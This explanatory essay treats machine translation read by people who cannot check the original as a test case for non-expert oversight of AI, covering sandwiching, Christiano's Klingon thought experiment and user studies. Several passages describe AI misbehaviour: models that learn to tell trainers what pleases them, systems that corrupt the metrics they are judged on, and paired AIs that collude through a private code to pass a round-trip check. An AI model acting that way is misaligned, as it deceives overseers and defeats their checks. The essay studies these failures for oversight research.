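# Machine translation users who cannot read the original, as a test case for non-expert oversight of AI

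## Who can check a translation, and what overseeing AI without expertise means

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text or speech from one language into another, by dedicated software such as Google Translate or by a chatbot. Many of its users read only one of the two languages but act on the translation anyway, so they have to decide how far to trust a text whose accuracy they cannot judge directly. A person who must approve the work of an AI system with more expertise than she has is in a similar position. AI safety researchers began studying this problem well before such systems were common, and people already face a version of it every day when they use machine translation.

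In an invented example, an English speaker who reads no Polish rents a flat in Kraków. Her landlord sends her a message, she pastes it into a translation app, and the app returns, "The plumber is coming on Thursday morning. You can use the boiler until then." The landlord had written that she should leave the boiler off until then.

She can check that the English is grammatical and that the content is plausible, since landlords do send plumbers. She can also check that it fits the context, since she reported a leak on Monday and the message came from the usual number. If the Polish contains a name or a date in figures, she can match that against the English. But none of these checks can establish that the English agrees with the Polish. Checking grammar, plausibility and context catches only errors that produce nonsense or a message nobody would have sent, so it would miss a dropped "not"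 that left the message sensible.

### Fluency, adequacy and direction

Translation researchers have long distinguished fluency from adequacy. Fluency is how natural and well formed a translation reads in its own language, and adequacy is how much of the original's meaning it keeps. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, trace the distinction to a 1993 evaluation paper. The boiler message has high fluency but low adequacy.

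Fluent but inaccurate translations are common enough that researchers have collected examples. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study of users' trust, sorted machine output into good segments, segments with low fluency, and potentially misleading segments, which had high fluency and low adequacy. Its misleading example was a segment that every annotator had marked as leading the reader to a different meaning from that of a human reference translation. The annotators could tell because they had the reference. Xiao and colleagues wrote test sentences for an experiment in a museum. One was a Spanish sentence meaning roughly "I stepped on letters and signs from many languages", which was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages". Participants then had to pick the place it described from two pictures, one of a floor covered in characters and one of a wall of sticky notes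 about favourite foreign words. The mistranslation fits the sticky notes, and this kind of error is dangerous because the wrong meaning also makes sense.

The tenant is a monolingual user, someone who relies on a translation but can read only one of its two languages. The message she received was an inbound translation, into her own language. If she replies in English and the app translates her reply into Polish, that is an outbound translation. *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopet* (2019), which describes a tool for people writing in languages they don't know, distinguishes the two by what the user is responsible for. Someone browsing a foreign website is responsible for interpreting it correctly, while someone filling in a form in a foreign language is responsible for producing a correct message.

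The two users also lack different knowledge. The inbound user can see whether the output reads well but does not know what it should mean. The outbound user knows what it should mean but cannot tell whether it does, or even whether it is grammatical. Backtranslation, a popular remedy, involves translating the output back into the original language and comparing the result with the source. This gives the outbound user two texts she can read, but gives the inbound user a second text in the language she can't read.

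People often use machine translation in both directions. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) uses an older classification with three types: assimilation (getting the gist of foreign content), dissemination (sharing translated content with others) and communication (live exchange). Assimilation is inbound, dissemination is usually outbound, and a conversation translated on a phone switches direction each time the speaker changes.

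### What an approval is worth

Suppose someone asks the tenant to certify the translation. Her approval is evidence that the translation is correct only if she would have been less likely to approve a wrong one.

A little arithmetic makes this exact. Let *p* be the share of translations that are right, *a* the chance that she accepts a right one, and *b* the chance that she accepts a wrong one. Among the translations she accepts, the share that are right is

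*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, this reduces to *p*, and her approval adds no information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine translations in ten are right. If a bilingual checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, about 98.8% of the translations she accepts are right. If a monolingual reader accepts 95% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, rejecting the other half because they read oddly, the share is about 94.5%. If the wrong ones read as smoothly as the right ones, she accepts 95% of both, and the share stays at 90%.

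Fluency is a useful signal as long as wrong translations tend to read worse than right ones. A system can therefore improve while the reader's approval becomes less informative. If developers fix the clumsy errors first and the smooth ones remain, *p* goes up, but *b* moves towards *a*.

People who cannot read the original can still test a translation system on inputs whose meaning they already know. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) studied users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, when it introduced a built-in translation feature. Some of them tested the feature this way, using symbolic or coded inputs. The study suggests that success on such inputs may lead people to infer that the feature works equally well on ordinary language, which they cannot check, and that users with little knowledge of the other language may accept its output by default. It did not measure either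 effect. Inferring quality on ordinary language from these tests would be weak reasoning, because performance on the inputs a user can check is evidence about the others only if the two kinds are alike.

Approval matters more when developers use it to train a system, because training then favours whatever people approve. A commenter on a 2021 blog post about AI oversight described the likely result as "something designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good".

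### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* started a line of experiments. The wider problem is scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, with labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. It is hard to study because researchers do not yet have the systems that worry people most.

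Cotra's answer was sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues note that the non-experts have a capable but untrustworthy system and no straightforward way to be certain that their decisions are correct, but the experts can catch mistakes before they do harm in the outside world. Cotra's candidate tasks included translation between English and French, with people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other as the non-experts.

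The parts of the two situations line up as follows.

| In translation | In AI oversight | Part in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Facts of the matter | What the output has to agree with |
| Translation system | AI system | Produces the output |
| Monolingual reader | Overseer | Must accept, reject or correct the output without seeing what it has to agree with |
| Bilingual checker | Domain expert | Can compare the output with what it has to agree with |

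*Automatic translation in public services* (İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen, 2026) reports a survey of Finnish public servants, and the survey's methods included all four parts. Respondents could comment in Finnish or Swedish, neither of which the first author reads. The team translated the comments with DeepL and Google Translate so that all three authors could work on the analysis. The second author, a native Finnish speaker with advanced Swedish, reviewed and corrected the output. Without her, the first author would have been in the same position as the tenant.

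Translation is a convenient test case because some people read both languages, and researchers can ask them afterwards who was right. Nobody can play that role for a superhuman system, one better at the task than every human expert, and this is one of several ways the comparison fails.

The overseer in the table is an inbound reader, which seems the closer match for most AI oversight. A manager who reads an AI system's summary of a case file gets fluent prose in her own language about documents she has not examined. Some overseers are more like outbound users. Someone who orders a computer program and can't read code knows what she wants but cannot inspect what she gets. The commenter who warned about work designed to look good also gave the older example of a business owner who relies on a lawyer to draft a contract. But these cases tend to become inbound ones when the owner asks the lawyer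 what clause nine means, or the customer asks the AI system to explain its code. Each then gets a fluent account of something she cannot check.

Much of the experimental work on translation concerns outbound users. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, had people produce Czech and Estonian texts from English with the help of backtranslation, paraphrases of the source and quality estimation, which is software that scores a translation or marks likely errors without a human reference translation. The Ptakopět pilot tested an earlier version of much the same set-up. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) deals with the decision to pass a translation on. These results should be applied to AI oversight with care, because the participants knew what the text was supposed to say and inbound readers do not. The museum experiment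 by Xiao and colleagues studied inbound users and so is more relevant, though only 63 of its 452 participants reported knowing no Spanish.

### How many people translate without a checker

For much of the history of machine translation, professional translators corrected the raw output before anyone relied on it. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) describes the shift from this arrangement to a public that uses raw output directly, including in healthcare, migration and emergency services. Carpuat and colleagues repeat a 2021 estimate that 99.97% of more than a billion users are not professional translators. They add that chatbots can translate as part of a larger task, so a reader may not realise that any translation has taken place.

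Google's own figures are of the same order. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026), a company post, reports that more than a billion people ask Google for help with translation each month, and that people translate around a trillion words a month, which works out at roughly a thousand words each. These totals don't measure how many users could have checked the result. About a third of Translate's mobile users use it to learn or practise a language, so they presumably know a little of it.

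Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, surveyed 2,520 people in health and social care, legal services, emergency services and the police through a paid online panel. A third of them, 829 people, had used machine translation at work, and 78% of those had used it in frontline or public-facing tasks. They most often needed to translate from English to Polish, which 220 people named, while 135 named Polish to English. Hardly any could have checked a translation in either direction. Six were native speakers of Polish, and Polish was not among the top five foreign languages in which respondents could read a restaurant menu. The fifth language had 33 readers, so at most 39 of the 829 could read even a menu in Polish.

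Of the 829 respondents, 262 said that they typically also relied on another person who spoke the language, though Vieira warns that such helpers may not be proficient themselves. For 72%, workplace training had never mentioned machine translation, but nearly nine in ten felt at least somewhat confident that they could use it to get across a language barrier. The panel was not a random sample, and about four-fifths of it worked in health or social care, so the one-in-three figure is better evidence that the practice is common than of exactly how common it is.

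The Finnish survey, run in autumn 2025, found heavier use but fewer people in the tenant's position. Of 449 respondents, 82% had used automatic translation at work, and 51% of those users did so at least weekly. Just over half of the users had used a chatbot to translate, against about a tenth in the British survey eighteen months earlier. The survey recruited through personal contacts and mailing lists, and police officers and other regulators dominate the sample, so the survey report does not treat it as representative. Most of this use was between Finnish, Swedish and English, which the respondents knew at least in part, so they could check the translations, though imperfectly. Their own knowledge of the languages was the aid they most often used alongside the software.

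The monolingual cases were named less often. Among the users, 14% named Finnish to Russian, 9% Finnish to Ukrainian and 7% Finnish to Arabic, while only a handful of respondents spoke Russian, Ukrainian or Arabic. As in Britain, outbound use was more common than inbound for each of these languages. İlkılıç and colleagues could not separate the answers of people who knew both languages from those of people who did not, so the high satisfaction they report (88% of users agreed that the tools had helped them achieve their objective) covers both groups. They are preparing a second survey, limited to users who lack one of the languages, to ask how they judge output they cannot verify.

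## The theoretical problem of training a translator when nobody reads both languages

The Finnish survey team had a colleague who could correct the translated comments. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published a thought experiment about translating between English and Klingon, the language of an alien species in *Star Trek*, when nobody could correct the translations. There is plenty of text in each language, but no text exists in both, and nobody speaks both.

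Developers train a language model on a mixture of English and Klingon text. By learning to predict the next word, the model becomes fluent in both languages. Christiano assumes that it then in some sense knows a good deal about what Klingon expressions mean, since keeping track of what a passage is about helps predict how it continues. So it ought to be able to translate a Klingon sentence into English. But its training has only rewarded it for continuing Klingon text in Klingon and English text in English.

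He does not ask the model for a neat equivalent of every word. It could explain that a phrase is an idiom expressing great uncertainty, or that a word names a small animal, perhaps something like a frog, and admit that it isn't sure. The problem is to find a training objective that would make the model try its best at this.

Researchers had already built systems that learn to translate without matched texts, an approach called unsupervised machine translation. A common method represents the texts of each language as points in a space and searches for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that lays one set of points over the other. Christiano found these systems impressive but thought they lagged behind what a large model understands. As far as he knew, none could describe its own uncertainty or explain a hard-to-translate phrase to a reader. They were also specific to translation,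 and he wanted a method that would also work on harder problems.

### Why feedback and debate give no usable signal

The standard way to train a model on a task with no answer key is to have people compare its outputs and reward it for the ones they prefer. Here the rater sees two English explanations of a Klingon sentence but does not know Klingon. When a wrong explanation reads as well as a right one, her preference gives no information about which one is accurate.

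The training may also do harm. Christiano had already described the general danger by comparing two policies a model might learn. One reports what the model has worked out, and the other gives whatever answer the model predicts will most please the trainer. Both policies give the true answer when the trainer can check it and a plausible one when she can't, so the scores do not separate them. The second may even score higher, because the truth sometimes looks a little wrong to people. He suspected that the second would often be simpler for a capable model to learn. A translation model that learned it would produce whatever English sentence a rater is most likely to believe.

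Debate is a scalable oversight method in which two models argue for different answers before a human judge. It is meant to narrow their disagreement to a small point the judge can settle herself. In Christiano's example, one model claims that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". The debaters could cite phrases containing the word, but each phrase is weak evidence, so the judge would have to average over many of them. To interpret any one phrase, she would also have to know what the rest of it means, which the debaters may dispute too. The disagreement therefore does not break down into easier ones.

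Even the debater who is right may be unable to show it. A good translator from Spanish does not remember all the documents that taught her what a particular word means, and a language model may not remember its sources either. The model's reading of "qapla" is a complex hypothesis supported only by its fit with a large amount of text.

Christiano accepts that developers today can often solve this problem by hiring someone who reads both languages, since most of what a language model knows came from some person. But he expects developers to train models that produce new knowledge, for example by searching over plans in realistic environments or by writing code and learning what works. No contractor will have that knowledge. Klingon stands for this later case, in which the model is superhuman.

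### Why not wait and see what happens?

If nobody can judge the output, people could act on it and judge the results. Christiano considers a model that reports an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money. A user who ignores such advice may fall behind competitors who follow it, but one who follows it can then oversee the system only by looking at the consequences.

He thinks this a poor substitute because people can't measure most of what they care about. A system that developers select purely for measured outcomes will tend to act on the world to make the measurements come out well, and may corrupt the measurements themselves. He gives the example of a company run entirely by tests on metrics that are easy to check. It would use up everything it could not measure, such as customer goodwill and the maintainability of its code, and its numbers would look fine for a while. Its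 owners know even its bank balance only through a statement, which could be false.

The same is true of translation on a small scale. If the tenant in Kraków turns on the boiler and it floods the kitchen, she learns too late that the translation was wrong. If the app had instead made a friendly message from the landlord sound curt, she might never find out.

### A helper that makes Klingon predictable

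Christiano's tentative remedy starts from the fact that a person who knows no Klingon can still check a prediction of the next word in a real Klingon text, because the text contains the answer. His scheme has four steps.

1. Alongside the language model, developers train a helper model that explains in English what Klingon phrases mean and supplies useful background.
2. They show a person part of a Klingon passage and ask which word comes next. She uses the helper's explanations to guess.
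3. They adjust the helper so that her guesses improve.
4. She then uses the same helper to judge proposed translations from Klingon into English, and her judgements become the reward for training a translator.

Suppose the helper claims that "qapla" means "minor success". If the word mostly appears just before feasts and songs of victory, a person who believes this claim will be repeatedly surprised by what follows the word, and training will push the helper towards "great success". Training thus combines many weak pieces of evidence without anyone having to argue over each one.

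The scheme applies a more general idea of Christiano's, learning the prior. A plainer account appears in Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which uses photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new photographs stand on grass. The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" fit the labelled set equally well. A neural network may pick up either, but a person finds the rule about the dog far more believable. So developers search for the set of notes *z* with the highest value of

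log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where *P*(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing any data, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that a person who accepts the notes would give to the label *y* for the example *x*. The sum runs over the labelled examples. In practice, models trained to imitate these human judgements would supply most of the numbers. For Klingon, *x* is the start of a passage, *y* is the next word, and the helper plays the part of *z*.

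The term *P*(*z*) is the difficult part. Without a good way to specify which helpers are believable, the search could settle on a copy of the Klingon model. This helper would give the person the next word, and her predictions would be excellent, but she would learn nothing about what the words mean. Christiano wrote that he had no credible strategy for representing such a prior over complex programs, and he called the scheme a "vague hope" rather than a concrete proposal. Barnes likewise describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. She adds that it may be impossible to put everything a model has learned into notes that a person can use, and she doubts whether anyone could do it for protein folding. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, treats the idea as an instructive exercise and not as a complete plan for alignment.

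### Dictionaries, prompts and other replies

Several readers of Christiano's post thought that the problem might be easier than he suggested. One proposed a debate in which each debater would produce a complete English–Klingon dictionary, and the judge would pick a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary better helped her understand it. This avoids the regress over "qapla", because each debater commits to a meaning for every word in the passage at once. The same reader noted that a debater might win by manipulating the judge.

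Christiano answered that this was nearly his own scheme, but he would make some changes. He would train the dictionary along with the model, since repeating a debate over full dictionaries many times would take too many resources. He would also replace the dictionary with a model that answers questions about meaning, because a person with only a Spanish–English dictionary translates badly. The judge would need a standard for "more help", and he thought the best candidate was whether it helped her predict the next word. With those changes, the dictionary debate becomes the helper. He conceded that for translation a very crude prior might be enough, little more than the expectation that the helper should mostly just explain what terms mean, and that his post had been a little too pessimistic in that respect.

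As a shortcut, the same reader suggested having the model fill in the translation in an English sentence reporting what researchers had concluded a certain Klingon phrase roughly meant after analysing it. Christiano replied that this works only if the correct translation is reasonably likely to appear in English text. At best, the model predicts what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon, so the method could not take anyone beyond what people can already do. That is a serious limit if Klingon stands for knowledge that no person has.

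Another reader asked why the helper's explanations should be true, since a spurious explanation might lead to the right next word just as well. A third thought that wrong meanings would usually produce wrong predictions and so be noticed, but was not certain that there would be enough such corrections. The answer probably varies from word to word. Confusing "great" with "minor" would make many predictions wrong. But if the helper swapped the Klingon words for "left" and "right" throughout, the person's guesses would hardly get worse, because nearly everything said about one could equally be said about the other, at least by a species whose habits we do not know. A commenter in the discussion *Is LLM Translation Without Rosetta Stone Possible* suspected that, in language models generally, some word meanings could be swapped while mostly preserving the associations between words.

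A later commenter doubted that missing feedback matters much, arguing that human feedback adds little to a model's ability to translate. The commenter also suggested that training on a pair such as English and Chinese, where bilingual people can check the translations, might teach habits that carry over to Klingon, such as admitting uncertainty. The habits could well carry over, but whether accuracy does too depends on how closely Klingon resembles the languages people can check, and nobody in the thought experiment can find that out.

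### Translating there and back

Translating a text back into its original language seems to offer a way to check the translation without a bilingual reader. *Alignment as Translation*, an essay posted on the same online forum, discusses using this check as a training signal. The essay treats alignment as a problem of translating from the concepts in which people think about what they want into whatever terms a machine works in. Its running analogy is paying Korean speakers for successful translations from English, which is difficult because the person paying has to know which translations succeeded. One possibility is to have one group translate from English into Korean and another translate back, then reward both when the result matches the original.

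A commenter described a version of this problem set in a game world. A person gives instructions to one AI system, which acts on them. A second system watches and reports what happened, and the person rewards both if the report resembles her instructions. The commenter expected the pair to settle into a bad equilibrium in which the first system writes the instructions down somewhere in the game and the second reads them out. The report would then match the instructions perfectly, even though the first system had carried out none of them.

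Backtranslation tests whether *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*, where *f* is the translation out and *g* is the translation back. Passing shows that *f* has kept enough information for *g* to recover the original, so a translator that dropped the word "not" would fail. But any consistent code passes, so the test does not settle which foreign sentence should stand for which English one. Suppose that the tenant writes to her landlord that she has left the boiler off, and the app swaps the Polish words for "on" and "off" in both directions. The landlord reads that the boiler is on, while the tenant reads in the backtranslation that it is off, as she wrote.

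A second translator who had learned Polish independently, from Poles, would return "on" and expose the swap. The test therefore depends on how independent the second translator is. Rewarding both translators for a match undermines it, because they can earn the reward with a private code as well as with good Polish. Users who run a backtranslation through ordinary software are better off, since developers mostly train such systems on sentences that people have translated, and later experiments measure how much backtranslation helps these users. *Alignment as Translation* also mentions giving the Korean text to another Korean speaker and watching what he does. That would catch the swap, but it requires a Korean speaker whom the translators have not trained, and Christiano's set-up has no Klingon speaker to consult.

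The essay's author doubted that incentives would be any easier to specify than the thing one wants, and pressed the point in an exchange with a commenter about gradual improvement. The commenter hoped to remove 95% of the problems first, then use the resulting system to help design a better one, and so on until almost no risk remained. The author compared this to using a dictionary that is 95% accurate to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help with translation. The dictionary might confuse asking the friend how he would put an idea with asking him how the person asking should put it. His answers to the two questions would look much the same until a case came up where the difference mattered. Clever use of the same dictionary can't reduce its error, because the missing 5% has to come from somewhere else. The commenter thought it could come from trying things and seeing whether the system did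 what one wanted. The author objected that the failures that matter are rare, so trial and error would produce few examples of them. The two did not settle this, and the commenter admitted to having only an intuition, not a good argument, that improvement would continue into the rare cases.

### What unmatched texts can determine

Translating a text into another language and back cannot show which translator is correct, because any consistent code passes that test. The obvious additional test is whether the translations make sense. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is enough. Most of the team belonged to Project CETI, which studies the communication of sperm whales, a real case with no matched texts and no bilinguals.

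"A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" defines a correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid fluent in English and whale would give, and measures a translator's error as the share of source texts on which it differs from hers. The learner receives *m* untranslated source texts and a *prior*, a probability distribution that scores how plausible any English text is as a translation. A language model could supply the scores, perhaps prompted with a description of whales so that it gives low scores to text about smartphones, which whales do not discuss. The learner then chooses, from a fixed family of candidate translators, the one whose outputs are the most plausible taken together.

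The theory needs some strong assumptions. The mermaid's translator must be among the candidates, and the prior must never give one of her translations a probability of zero. The main analysis also assumes that every candidate is one-to-one, so that different originals always get different translations. Every candidate, right or wrong, would therefore pass a perfect round-trip test. The results concern what the texts determine in principle and don't cover how much computation it would take to find the best translator.

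One of their two models of language assumes no grammar at all. It supposes only that some fraction *α* of possible texts is nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and that neither language contains them. With at least 99% probability, the chosen translator's error is then at most of the order of

ln |Θ| / (*α* · min(*m*, |*T*|)),

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |*T*| is the number of different texts in the source language. The reason is roughly this. Each time a wrong translator mistranslates a text, there is a chance *α* that the result is nonsense, which gives it away. With invented numbers, take a translator that gets one text in twenty wrong, with *α* at 10%. Over 10,000 texts it makes 500 mistakes, and the chance that none of them comes out as nonsense is 0.9 to the power 500, or about one in 10²³. A wrong translator is therefore almost certain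 to fail, unless there are so many candidates that a few survive by luck, which is why |Θ| appears in the formula. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound: for some families of translators, no method of learning can do much better.

In the other model, a language is a set of facts about which things stand in some relation, such as which animals eat which. The illustration uses three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four English ones, "sharks eat sharks", "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like creatures). "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it presumably means "eat". "Siarc" is the only word that appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English. "Eog" must then be salmon, and "bennog" herring.

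If the sentence about sharks eating sharks is removed from both languages, the remaining Welsh sentences could mean either that sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring, or that salmon eat herring and herring eat mysidacea. On the second reading, an English speaker would find every translation fluent and true, though every one would be wrong. More copies of the same Welsh sentences would not help her. The theorem for this model similarly includes an error term of order log *n* / (*α*²*d*) that does not shrink however many source texts the learner sees. Here *n* is the number of things the English speakers talk about, *d* is the average number of facts about each, and *α* is now the extent to which the two languages agree on the facts. Ambiguity falls as the languages become richer, so translating a complex language requires less common ground than translating a simple one.

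The team tested both models on computer-generated languages, and the errors behaved as the theorems predict. The relational model had only nine or ten things in it. The team did not test a human language or any whale recordings, and they present the work as a first step.

These results qualify the first section's point about plausibility. The tenant could learn very little from a single plausible message, but thousands of them from one consistent translator can reveal a great deal about its accuracy, because a consistent mistake sooner or later produces something absurd. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a translator that renders "reef" as "ocean basin" throughout a conversation about sea turtles. The language model GPT-3 assigned the result a probability about a thousand times lower than that of the correct version, presumably because its training text reflected that turtles do not live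 on the deep ocean floor.

But the argument works only if the translator is much simpler than the language. Translating does not require information about where turtles live, and a translator without it cannot adjust its mistakes to keep the story consistent. Christiano's model has that information, since it is fluent in both English and Klingon. If training rewarded it for sounding believable, it could change the turtles as well as the reef so that the story still made sense. The theorem would then offer little protection, because the family of candidates would have to include translators about as complex as the language model that judges them. The theorem also gives no method for confirming that its assumptions hold in a particular case, and a person who reads only English could not confirm them for Klingon.

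Decipherers of ancient languages have had more than plausibility to rely on. According to Ars Technica's *What happens when you put AI to work deciphering lost languages?* (2026), every deciphered ancient language had an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known related language. Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, has neither and remains undeciphered. Everyday machine translation has plenty of anchors. *True Zero-shot MT*, a survey of translation with little or no data, notes that translation systems and language models train on millions of matched sentences. The success of today's systems is therefore weak evidence about how well translation would work without anchors.

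Goldwasser and colleagues also ask whether anyone could tell that such a translator had succeeded. Millions of fluent, mutually consistent translations would be a good sign, though they point out that a language model's probability score ought to measure much the same thing. If the translations as a whole closely match the prior, a person could use them to predict what comes next whether or not they were correct. They call the result a philosophical quandary, in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

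## Experiments on what readers notice without help

In 2021 two people acted out a job interview over text chat, with Google Translate between them. The parent, writing in English, told a prospective nanny that one child was allergic to cashews, and asked about training with an EpiPen, an emergency adrenaline injector. The nanny, who was using Igbo, took the translation to mean that the child was stubborn, and replied that he could handle stubborn children. The parent thought he meant that he could manage a severe allergy, and the two moved on. The nanny later told the researchers that he had understood everything, and realised his mistake only when he saw the transcript. Both had found the faulty conversation natural, as in the quandary Goldwasser and colleagues imagined.

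### Judging and repairing a translated chat

Robertson and Díaz, in *Understanding and Being Understood*, collected 19 machine-translated chats between someone writing in English and someone writing in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. Participants saw translations of their partner's messages but not the originals. In 15 of the chats, the English writer did not know the other language but the partner knew both, so the researchers could show the partner both versions afterwards and ask what had gone wrong. Of 628 messages, 236 had caused a misunderstanding or needed a correction.

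Participants judged the translations by how well the text read and how smoothly the conversation flowed. One was sure they had understood everything the other person was trying to say. In another chat, the Igbo speaker reported no confusion, while his partner said she would have been "super frustrated" in real life. The app translated better in one direction than in the other, and the person receiving the better translations could not see how badly their own messages were being translated.

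When a message did seem odd, readers struggled to tell whether the translation or the writer was responsible. A participant playing a landlord blamed the software when it left Igbo words untranslated. Later his tenant wrote, "Please, when can you get someone to fix this ceiling?", which the software translated as "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling". He thought the tenant was being rude. Someone who can't read the original can always attribute an oddity to the writer, so even a visible oddity is weak evidence of a mistranslation.

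Readers who noticed a problem usually ignored it. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages in which the reader passed over the confusing part, 21 in which they guessed, and 20 in which they asked for clarification. In eight more, the reader repeated, simplified or replied in general terms. These counts are rough, since they depend partly on what people mentioned in interviews. Ignoring and guessing kept the conversation going, but they hid the failure from the partner, who took any relevant reply as a sign that the message had got through. One Igbo speaker wished his partner a good time. The app produced "I have a night time", and the reader concluded that the speaker was willing to work nights. Neither discovered the mistake during the chat.

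Some participants tried to prevent errors by writing more simply. They had sensible theories, for example that the software handles idioms and long sentences badly, but found them hard to apply. One kept simplifying a request to a cleaner until the polite question he would normally have asked became "I want this building cleaned by tomorrow".

The chats probably understate monolingual users' difficulties in one respect, because the bilingual partners could sometimes work out the English idiom behind a literal translation. But they may overstate them in another, because everyone knew they were acting, and a real parent might have asked more about the allergy.

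### Clumsy wording and wrong meaning

The chats mixed clumsy translations with misleading ones, so they cannot show which does more damage to trust. In the earlier pilot study *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat tried to separate the two effects by showing people in the United States five translated news passages, supposedly from one system. The first three and the last were good. The fourth was good for 29 people, clumsy for 32, and fluent but misleading for 28. Participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then read a human translation and reported whether their trust had changed.

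Readers' average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy passage, then recovered after the next good one. It fell by only 0.21 after the misleading passage, and the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Readers' average trust in the misleading passage itself was 3.00 before they saw the human translation and 3.11 afterwards, a difference well within chance. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading passage to reduce trust the most, because the human translation would show readers that they had been misled. In an earlier experiment on recognising faces, people lost more trust in a system when they had accepted its wrong suggestion than when they had rejected it.

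Readers may have missed the contradiction, so this result doesn't show that they care more about style than truth. Martindale and Carpuat checked that participants understood the machine translation, but not that they understood the human one. They also used only one passage for each kind of error, and the clumsy passage was fairly inaccurate. It was so hard to follow that half of the participants who had answered every other comprehension question correctly got the one about this passage wrong. The passage's meaning, as well as its wording, may therefore have reduced their trust.

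The result matters because the kinds of errors that systems make have changed. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) tested translation systems on subjects far from their training data. Translations from the older statistical systems mostly kept the meaning but read badly, while those from neural systems mostly read well but lost the meaning. The dissertation *When Good MT Goes Bad* reports a similar contrast between statistical and early neural systems, but adds that improving a system's overall quality reduces fluent errors.

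Readers judge plausibility as well as fluency. In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) measured "believability", a reader's impression of how likely a translation is to match an original they haven't seen. They hired 63 professional translators to rate machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. The translators scored fluency and believability from the English alone, then scored adequacy with the source in front of them.

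In one talk, a speaker who had lost his film negatives in a fire said that the negative of one film, "Sputnik", was downtown and survived. One system translated this as "spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city, he didn't touch it", which few readers would believe. Another produced "'putnik' was an interactive film", which is also wrong but far more believable.

Believability followed fluency closely, with a correlation of 0.94. About 22% of the translations that scored below average on adequacy still scored above average on believability, and the published percentages imply that about 83% of the better translations did too. If a reader accepted every translation that seemed believable, the acceptance rates in the first section's formula would be *a* = 0.83 and *b* = 0.22, and the share of adequate translations would rise from 52% in the whole set to about 80% among those she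 accepted.

A careful reader without the original can do much better than chance, at least with systems like these. Martindale and colleagues chose systems they expected to make many fluent errors, and the raters were language professionals who spent about two minutes on each item. The Arabic system, the best of the three, had the highest share of believable errors, at 26%. But the share was 22% for Korean, the weakest, and 19% for Farsi, so these data do not show that better systems always make more believable errors.

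### The museum experiment

Xiao and colleagues tested museum visitors instead of professionals, and recorded what people did with a translation as well as what they thought of it. At Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find something she had lost. Each visitor completed four trials. In each one:

1. The visitor read a Spanish message describing a place, with an English translation, and rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic.
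2. She chose which of two pictures showed the place.
3. She rated her confidence in the choice on a five-point scale.
4. She learned whether the choice was right.

The first translation was accurate, so that visitors started with some reason to trust the system. The second and third contained errors, and the last was accurate. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three types of error, which differed in whether they affected the wording or the meaning and whether they pointed to the wrong picture.

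| Type of error | Meaning of the Spanish | English translation | Right picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy wording, harmless | I looked at the children's books in the library room | I looked at the children's bros in the library room | A child using a display in a library | Books in a gift shop |
| Wrong meaning, harmless | There were several small screens | There were several girls in glasses | A globe of screens showing women in glasses | A video of one person speaking |
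| Wrong meaning, harmful | There were several small screens | There were several girls in glasses | A group of framed screens | An audience watching a girl in glasses |

The last two rows contain the same mistranslation. It is harmless when the right picture happens to include women in glasses, but it misleads the visitor when the wrong picture does. So whether an error matters depends on the decision the person makes from the translation as well as on the text.

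The results differed sharply between the three groups of visitors, which were based on how well they said they knew Spanish. In the table below, "no" means that Xiao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from accurate translations.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed clumsy wording | Noticed wrong meaning | Chose worse after harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
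| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

In the statistical model, harmful errors cut the odds of choosing the correct picture to about a ninth, which is equivalent to falling from 90% right to 50%. Knowing some Spanish did not prevent this.

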